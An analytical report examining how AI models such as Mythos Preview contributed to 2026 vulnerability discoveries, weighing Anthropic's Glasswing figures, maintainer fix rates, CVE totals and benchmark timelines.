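Anthropic has published more than most companies about the stages between a suspected flaw and a fix. On 7 April 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives separate results for the two efforts.

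The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month, or roughly 200 each. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were rated high or critical. Its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but the update doesn't include a figure. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

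Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source results, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own software without any public record. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* confused the two sets of results. It attributed the partners' 10,000 finds to 1,000 open-source projects and added that developers had patched only 97. Those 97 patches were for flaws found in the separate open-source search, so the implied fix rate of about 1% mixes the two sets.

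### From 23,019 candidates to 65 advisories

By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures mix the model's own claims, human confirmations and a projection:

| Stage | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | Model's claim |
| Candidates rated high or critical | 6,202 | Model's claim |
| Of the 6,202, reviewed by people | 1,752 | Count |
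| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | Human review |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | Human review |
| High or critical, if the rest are similar | nearly 3,900 | Projection |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | about 530 | Partly the model's rating |
| Of the 530, patched | 75 | Count, probably incomplete |
| Of the 530, published in an advisory | 65 | Count |

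The projection applies the 62.4% confirmation rate from 1,752 reviewed findings to all 6,202. Sampling error in that rate is only about two percentage points either way. A bigger uncertainty is whether the reviewed findings were typical, since Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones. If reviewers confirmed the other 4,450 at half the rate, the total would be about 2,500. The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, and reviewers might upgrade some of those.

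The figure of 530 also includes 175 findings, about a third of the total, that were rated high or critical only by the model. They were among 1,129 findings that Anthropic had sent without human review at the request of some maintainers. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects.

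Anthropic said the number of patches was small because most reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and maintainers already had too much to do. It also said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only bugs already patched, it suffers from selection too, because it leaves out the slower fixes. With 455 of the 530 still unpatched, the true average could be much longer.

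In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the finds, but the missing detail bothered him. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it.

### Severity before and after review

Reviewers found that Mythos Preview overrated the severity of real flaws more often than it reported flaws that did not exist. Of the 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical, they judged 165 (9%) to be false and another 493 (28%) to be real but less serious.

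Mythos Preview's critical ratings were its least reliable. Elektroniktidningen reported in May that experts had downgraded 88% of them, mostly to high. Experts had agreed closely with the model's ratings on the first 198 reports in April, but that agreement was a poor guide to its later critical ratings.

Maintainers seem to give lower ratings still. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The two percentages may not cover the same findings, because a finding has a maintainer's rating only if the maintainer provided one, usually in a published advisory, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers are probably more likely to write advisories for serious flaws, so if they rated every finding, the share rated high or critical could be below 51.3%.

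CyberGym scores don't reflect severity, because a task counts the same whether the flaw is trivial or dangerous. Severity matters much more in announcements, since their headlines usually use the words "critical" and "high".

### The totals in November

Anthropic updated its public dashboard on 2 November. The table compares the updated totals with those from May. The May count of confirmed findings comes from The Next Web. All figures cover every severity level.

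| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. They had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The confirmed findings also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

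Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had gone to maintainers. The other 3,225 reports sent out, 63% of the total, had not been independently checked, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives.

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity judges the same data much more harshly. He compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6%, and calls this "a staggering failure". Cornelißen traces the 217 to entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of hashes for individual findings, whereas Anthropic counts 629 patches in total. The comparison is also unfair to the maintainers because the 37,966 includes flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 12% in the table is a better measure, although some of the reports were only days old.

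Other accounts of the ledger overstate how many vulnerabilities were confirmed. The ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 5,276 remain after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes those 5,276 as validated vulnerabilities, but no independent reviewer had checked thousands of them.

Duplicates rose especially fast, from two in early September to about 1,670 by November, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings, and puts a bug that was already known under "withdrawn", so the increase mostly shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs more than once. Garrity instead took the increase as a sign that other people were finding and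 fixing the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited.

On 8 October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but less than four weeks later its corrected count was 3,225. Duplicates made up about 22% of the ledger. If the same share of all 37,966 candidates were duplicates, about 29,400 would remain before anyone removed false positives.

### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

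GitHub and its owner Microsoft did much more checking before reporting AI findings to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot called Codename MDASH. It began with thousands of unchecked AI findings and ended with 99 verified reports, which the maintainers of six open-source projects received privately.

Microsoft's MAI Cyber model first scanned six open-source projects, including the image-processing program ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. GitHub's security team then removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out fixes. They spent about two days on each project.

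If there were 3,000 raw findings, about 3% became reports. The other 97% wouldn't all have been false, since the process also removed duplicates. The filtering also saved maintainers time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report normally took 30 minutes to an hour. At that pace, 3,000 raw findings would take at least 1,500 hours, compared with 50 to 100 hours for the 99 reports.

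By 15 November, the projects had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities (56%), compared with 12% of Glasswing's reports. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-assisted search service, reports that projects had fixed 80% of the service's 120 checked findings. Checking the findings and proposing fixes probably helped in both cases. However, the pilot covered six projects chosen from a GitHub security funding programme, while Glasswing sent reports to 680 projects, many of which may have had less time or money to deal with them.

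Part of the gap may come from how a fix is defined. Only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had reached an official release. Anthropic's dashboard describes its 629 patches as released, although under its glossary a patch need only have "landed". If only released fixes counted, the pilot's rate would be 14%, barely above Glasswing's, but the pilot's reports had probably had less time to lead to released fixes.

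### Successes that never reach the public record

Selection can also make a system look weaker than it is. Under an embargo, a finder keeps a vulnerability secret while the developers fix it. Anthropic notes that the usual wait is 90 days, but if a patch is released sooner, the details are held back for about 45 days after its release. A bug found in October may therefore stay out of public records until January, and by then its finder may have released a better model.

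Flaws found in private code may never be made public. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. That is over twenty times the number of open-source patches by 22 May. Anthropic says this is largely because companies can fix their own code without going through volunteers. Such work sometimes leaves indirect signs, such as a Palo Alto Networks release that contained over five times as many patches as usual.

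When two systems find the same real-world bug, the slower one usually gets no credit, whereas a benchmark would give both full credit. VulnCheck found several ledger entries in June where the patch came before Anthropic's report. It also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

Published overlaps between searches provide one of the few ways to estimate how many bugs a search missed. Suppose one search finds 100 bugs in a program, an independent search finds 80, and 20 bugs are in both sets. The first search found a quarter of the second set, so it may have found a quarter of all the bugs, which would put the total at about 400. Two AI systems probably tend to find the same easy bugs, which would make this estimate too low. Outsiders can't do the calculation for most of Anthropic's withdrawn findings, because an entry withdrawn before publication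 shows only a hash and a date.

Maintainers sometimes slow or pause the handling of vulnerability reports. By May, several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, closed its vulnerability team from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026) says in *Newsletter #017* that the team published no CVEs during the break, although reports arrived at only slightly below the usual rate. September was still the team's busiest month so far, with 34 CVEs in little more than two weeks of work.

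Anthropic's new scanning service also selects projects by capacity. Help Net Security reports that the service is meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. Its fix rates may therefore look better than those for open-source software in general.

A success rate calculated from public finds is too low if embargoes and duplicates keep successes out of the count, and too high if failed searches go unreported. Both can happen at once, and without knowing how large each effect is, nobody can tell whether the overall rate is too high or too low.

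### What an announcement needs to disclose

An announcement needs six pieces of information before readers can compare it with a benchmark score. Anthropic's May update on open-source software gave some of them:

| Information | What it makes possible | Anthropic's May update |
|---|---|---|
| Targets tried, including those with no finds | Calculating the share of searches that succeed | Over 1,000 projects, but not how many had no finds |
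| Attempts per target | Telling a reliable system from one that needs many tries | Not given |
| Total cost, including human checking | Comparing systems at the same budget | Not given |
| False positives | Calculating precision | 9.4% of the reviewed findings that the model rated serious |
| Severity according to an outside judge | Separating dangerous flaws from minor ones | 62.4% of the same findings confirmed as high or critical |
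| Fixes | Checking whether maintainers acted on the reports | 75 of about 530 serious ones |

XBOW's list of outcomes for its HackerOne reports was unusually useful because it included rejections and duplicates. OpenAI disclosed different kinds of results after it searched the Linux kernel in October 2026. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenAI's system produced 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 of them, and wrote 948 working exploits that turned limited access to a machine into full control.

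The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit. Readers can calculate from the reported figures that 74% of the candidates were reproducible, and they can compare the cost with that of another system or a human team. OpenAI also reported that other contributors patched more than 100 kernel flaws of the same general kind during the ten-day search, which gives some idea of how much similar work was under way. But the model was unreleased, and OpenAI was still working with the kernel's developers to report the bugs, so independent assessments of severity and most of the fixes were still to come.

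Even with all six items, readers couldn't tell how many flaws a system missed. To estimate that, a developer could run the same system with the same budget on older versions of the software that have known vulnerabilities, as Microsoft did with two Windows components.

Developers who disclose their results only afterwards can also omit targets where the system found nothing. Anthropic's hashes don't prevent this, because an unsuccessful search produces no finding to hash. Developers could address this by publishing a hash of their full target list and budget before they start. When they later released the list, anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that no targets had been dropped.

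## Public vulnerability counts and the timing of benchmark gains

Public CVE records come from hundreds of separate organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), mostly software vendors and security research groups, so no AI developer can choose which finds the records include. The total number of records covers flaws that people, fuzzers and AI systems find, usually without distinguishing between them. If AI systems had begun to find vulnerabilities in large numbers, this total should have risen. It rose very steeply, but mostly from May 2026 on, and the slower growth before that had other causes.

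Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts the records by date of publication:

| CVEs published | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 8,649 | 11,913 | 14,615 |
| April to June | 11,660 | 11,677 | 20,289 |
| July to September | 8,511 | 11,535 | 36,933 |
| October | 3,548 | 4,235 | 17,004 |
| Whole year | 39,718 | 47,801 | 100,928 by 21 November |

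The total barely changed during most of 2025, then quadrupled between October 2025 and October 2026. Poleg (2026) gets nearly the same result from the US National Vulnerability Database, with 9,919 CVEs in July 2026 compared with Epoch's 9,757. The database republishes the CVE Program's records, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Minor flaws don't seem to explain the rise. The share of CVEs rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, although CNAs may have started rating flaws as more severe. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the critical share has roughly halved as the total has grown, but in Epoch's records it was 9.5% in 2024, 8.3% in 2025 and 10.9% in 2026.

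### How far the total exceeded forecasts

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the number of CVEs each year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), FIRST's February forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. By mid-year, FIRST expected about 66,000. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes CVE volume as more than 46% above the original forecast.

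The 46% figure uses a much lower baseline than the published median of 59,427. It matches a calculation in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), which compares the first four months with a forecast of 43,757 CVEs for the year, fewer than in 2025. The revised forecast was only about 11% higher than the median, so the data up to April had not been a great surprise.

CVE publications passed the revised forecast in September. At October's pace, the year would end with about 123,000 CVEs, just above the top of FIRST's original forecast interval.

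### Old flaws with new numbers

Most of the growth in early 2026 came from changes in record-keeping. GitHub, which publishes advisories for open-source software, issued 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier. Gamblin attributes this to a larger team and a campaign to give CVE numbers to flaws GitHub had already listed under its own numbering system. VulnCheck, which assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities that no other CNA has claimed, increased its total from 26 to 837.

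Subtracting these two from the totals leaves about 15,130 CVEs for the first four months of 2025 and 15,140 for the same months of 2026. The combined count from all other CNAs was therefore almost unchanged, although some individual counts changed a lot. Mozilla's rose from 73 to 176, partly because of its work with Anthropic, and Chrome's rose from 52 to 252, while a large publisher of WordPress plugin flaws issued 1,391 fewer CVEs than the year before.

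Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* likewise found that only 24 of the 100 most prolific CNAs had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. Its statistical model dates an earlier acceleration to October 2022, well before AI systems could have caused it. The analysis predates the record months from August 2026 on, so it can't show whether more CNAs have sped up since.

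CNAs also differ in what they count. The Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024 and assigns a CVE number to almost any bug fix, on the grounds that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. Meissner (2026), in *Re* on the oss-security mailing list, quotes a count of 432 kernel CVEs published within 32 hours in July 2026. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed all 481 published so far that month and concluded that none generally called for an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular setups.

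If Mozilla had followed the kernel's policy, the 316 bugs it grouped into three CVEs for Firefox 150 would have added more than 300 CVEs to the April total.

Grouping also hides much of what AI systems found. Gamblin estimates that AI-discovered flaws made up less than 1% of CVEs up to April, and VulnCheck had traced 40 CVEs to Anthropic's researchers. By then, Anthropic's models had led to 271 fixes in one version of Firefox alone. Even for single flaws, credit depends on what the finder chooses to mention. In November, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Outlook email program that attackers were already using. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Patch-Flut im November* (2026) points out that Microsoft's acknowledgement to one of the finders mentions Claude. A search that only looked for AI companies among the finders could easily miss this flaw.

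The growth after April is much harder to attribute to record-keeping. At the rate Gamblin forecast, GitHub and VulnCheck would together have added about 1,350 CVEs a month, but the monthly total rose by more than 11,000 between April and October. The kernel's 481 CVEs in July were less than a tenth of that month's increase over the previous year.

Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large vendors and open-source projects, excluding VulnCheck and including GitHub only for flaws in its own products. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490, and the count rose to around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch warns that more interest in finding bugs may explain part of the increase, and the group still includes the Linux kernel, with its unusual policy. Even so, the fivefold rise in serious flaws among established CNAs is the best evidence in the public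 totals that AI has changed how many vulnerabilities people find.

### Microsoft's monthly updates

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month, which gives a long series from one company. IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026) reproduces monthly counts compiled by the technology site BleepingComputer:

| Microsoft fixes | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 279 | 254 |
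| April to June | 270 | 508 |
| July to September | 327 | 2,017 |
| October and November | 235 | 2,646 |
| Total | 1,111 | 5,425 |

The source gives a total of 5,155 for 2026, but its monthly figures add up to 5,425. Counts also vary with what they include. BleepingComputer's count of 1,235 for November includes 142 flaws in the Edge browser. Without them the count is 1,093, the figure given in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026). These differences are small compared with the trend. Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in all of 2020, its previous record year, when it fixed 1,261 according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

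Microsoft's explanation for its large patch releases changed within a few months. It told CRN (*Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*, 2026) that its April release did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries, and that it had credited one flaw to an Anthropic researcher using Claude. In May, Microsoft (2026) said that its own AI tools and outside researchers working with AI had found many of that month's flaws. Techzine's *Microsoft patches 137 vulnerabilities and deploys AI scanner* (2026) attributes 16 of the 137 (12%) to Microsoft's AI scanner, MDASH, though two of those 16 had been fixed in April. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that by July a Microsoft executive was telling Windows users to expect "a higher volume of security updates" because of AI.

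Microsoft sells AI security tools, so it has an interest in giving AI the credit, and it doesn't publish the share of fixes that came from AI. The number of fixes also depends on how many engineers Microsoft assigns to writing and testing them. But that number was slightly lower in early 2026 than a year earlier, then rose about sixfold in the third quarter, which fits Microsoft's account of when AI began to matter.

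Attackers' use of new flaws has not increased in the same way. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Krebs on Security reports that the agency had added 217 entries in 2026 by November, when CNAs had published about 95,000 CVEs. After Microsoft's September release, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro wrote in a company blog post quoted by CyberScoop (2026) that exploitation had not risen in step, "yet". The new finds may still have been important, because defenders may have fixed some of them before attackers found them.

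### Palo Alto Networks' 26 CVEs

Palo Alto Networks normally discloses fewer than five CVEs a month. On 13 May 2026, it announced 26, covering 75 issues, after scanning more than 130 of its products with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company's *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) says this was the first monthly release in which AI models had found most of the vulnerabilities.

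flyingpenguin's *Palo Alto Defenders Guide Refutes Mythos Claim* (2026) checked the announcement against the company's own list of advisories and found only 23 CVEs with that date. Three of the 23 affected products from CyberArk, a business that Palo Alto Networks said it had left out of its count. That leaves 20, still at least four times the usual number. Five other numbers in the same sequence had no public page, so the company may have been holding some records back.

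The increase is real but probably overstates any lasting change, because the company had just completed its first AI scan of code written over many years. None of the 23 was critical, and only three were rated High. Real attacks revealed a critical flaw in the company's firewalls. The first known attempt to exploit it was on 9 April, two days after the company began testing Mythos Preview, so the scan had almost no chance of finding the flaw first.

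### How long finds take to reach the records

A CVE's publication date can be months or years after someone found the flaw. The published cases vary enormously:

| Case | What the interval covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, October 2024 | Report to fix | Same day |
| OpenSSL, September 2024 | Report to published fix | 30 days |
| Palo Alto Networks, May 2026 | Start of Mythos testing to patches | 36 days |
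| Chainguard, 2026 | First findings to first planned disclosures | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenSSL, January 2026 | Aisle's first report of one flaw to disclosure | 138 days |
| Anthropic's reports sent by 22 May 2026 | Report to patch | Over 164 days for most |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's totals for May and November. Anthropic had sent projects 1,596 reports by 22 May, and projects had made 629 patches by 2 November. Even if every patch addressed one of those reports, projects would have fixed only 39% of them after 164 days. The typical delay was therefore much longer than the two-week average Anthropic gave in May, unless Anthropic later withdrew many of those reports or missed many patches.

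The queue also grew between the two dates, as Anthropic sent 3,491 more reports and projects made 532 more patches. At that rate of patching, projects would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports without a patch. Many of those reports may turn out to be duplicates or false positives, but Anthropic's models have clearly found far more vulnerabilities than public records show.

Chainguard, a company that supplies open-source software, describes an even larger queue in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Its system had taken in more than 40,000 findings since June, and the company planned to disclose a first batch of about 50 on 28 September. Chainguard says the bottleneck was disclosure rather than writing patches.

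Developers had fixed all 50 flaws in the latest versions, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had requested a CVE. The flaws remained in older versions that many organisations still run. If such flaws now receive CVEs, the yearly total will rise even though developers had already fixed them in newer versions.

A delay matters more when finds are growing quickly. If the number of finds doubles every *D* months and each takes *L* months to appear, the records show this fraction of current finds:

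2^(−*L*/*D*)

Monthly CVEs tripled between April and October 2026, doubling about every 3.8 months. If discoveries grew at the same pace and took three months to appear, the October records would show only 58% of the number found that month. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, but a growing backlog makes growth look slower, and clearing it makes growth look faster. Some of Microsoft's autumn increase may come from fixing flaws it had found in the summer.

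### Benchmark and field milestones by date

Field entries use the date of the announcement or fix, except for the two finds in 2024, so many of the discoveries were earlier.

| Date | Record | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Field | Google reports an OpenSSL bug found with a model-written fuzz target |
| October 2024 | Field | Big Sleep finds a memory bug in SQLite |
| June 2025 | Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 scores 17.9% on CyberGym |
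| June 2025 | Field | XBOW announces first place in HackerOne's US ranking |
| August 2025 | Both | AI Cyber Challenge final: 86% of planted flaws found, and 25 real ones by the later count |
| September 2025 | Field | OpenSSL discloses three vulnerabilities, all found by Aisle |
| Late 2025 | Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 scores 50% on CyberGym |
| January 2026 | Field | OpenSSL discloses 12 vulnerabilities, all found by Aisle |
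| Early 2026 | Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 scores 66.6% on CyberGym |
| February 2026 | Field | Anthropic announces more than 500 finds by Opus 4.6 |
| March 2026 | Field | Anthropic and Mozilla announce 22 Firefox vulnerabilities |
| March 2026 | Field | Microsoft discloses a critical flaw found by XBOW's agent |
| April 2026 | Benchmark | Mythos Preview scores 83.1% on CyberGym |
| April 2026 | Field | Firefox releases fix 423 security bugs |
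| May 2026 | Benchmark | Microsoft's MDASH scores 88.45% on CyberGym |
| May 2026 | Benchmark | Mythos Preview runs its own code on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs |
| May 2026 | Field | Palo Alto Networks announces 26 CVEs |
| June 2026 | Field | curl fixes a record 18 vulnerabilities |
| July 2026 | Field | Microsoft's monthly fixes reach 622 |
| August 2026 | Benchmark | AESIR scores 97% on CyberGym |
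| September 2026 | Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym |
| October 2026 | Field | OpenAI's system writes 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel |
| November 2026 | Field | The year's CVE total passes 100,000 |

### Real finds with low scores, 2024 to 2025

Whether real-world discoveries came before or after benchmark gains depends on the benchmark. AI systems found real bugs in OpenSSL and SQLite, and one led HackerOne's US ranking, when the best model could reproduce less than a fifth of CyberGym's known vulnerabilities. On XBOW's benchmark of new puzzles, its system matched the best of five human testers in August 2024, a month before it submitted its first HackerOne report. In the AI Cyber Challenge, benchmark scores and real-world discoveries rose together between the 2024 semifinal and the 2025 final.

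These answers differ largely because the early CyberGym scores were for models with an ordinary scaffold, while the field results came from systems with fuzzers, automatic checks and many attempts per target. The AI Cyber Challenge scores also came from systems of this kind, and comparing the field results with them removes most of the field results' apparent lead in this period.

The early finds were also few. CNAs published slightly fewer CVEs in each successive quarter from January to September 2025, so these finds did not visibly increase the total.

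### The joint rise of early 2026

Between late 2025 and April 2026, the best single-model CyberGym score rose from 50% to 83.1%. In the same months, Aisle found every vulnerability in OpenSSL's January release and Anthropic's models found hundreds of flaws in Firefox. According to Krebs on Security (2026), XBOW's agent found a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity in a Microsoft product, without access to the source code. The dates of the benchmark gains and the discoveries match closely, partly because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview produced several of both.

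Results on CyberGym-E2E, which gives models no description of the flaw, support the same interpretation. The best score almost tripled from one generation of models to the next, which included Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6's benchmark and field results are consistent when they are for the same activity. It solved only 1.7% of the tasks in ExploitGym, which tests exploitation, and it was also poor at exploitation in Firefox. It found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox around the same time, but finding vulnerabilities is a different activity from exploiting them.

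The public totals don't show this joint rise. CNAs other than GitHub and VulnCheck published no more CVEs from January to April than in the same months a year earlier, and Microsoft's fixes fell slightly in the first quarter. The rise occurred only in a few projects that AI companies had searched intensively.

### Finds after CyberGym neared its ceiling

The monthly CVE count rose from 6,824 in May 2026 to 17,004 in October, while the best CyberGym score was less than 12 points below the maximum.

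On ExploitGym, where scores were still well below the maximum, the best published result rose from 17.5% for Mythos Preview to 42.4% for Astra, a factor of 2.4, although test conditions probably differed. Monthly CVEs grew by a factor of 2.6 between April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and September, when OpenAI released Astra. At its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the AI Security Institute's measure of task length would have about doubled over those five months. The best ExploitBench score reached 100% in the same period.

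The growth factors are similar partly by coincidence, because the CVE total includes flaws that people found without AI, and exploiting a flaw takes a different skill from discovering one. Still, real-world results are not clearly ahead of benchmarks that were far below their maximum scores in April.

More organisations were also using these models to search for bugs, through Project Glasswing from April and a similar OpenAI programme from May. Even without better models, wider use would uncover more bugs, which would then reach the public records over several months as vendors patched them. The steady rise in CVEs through October is at least as consistent with wider use as with continued improvement in the models.
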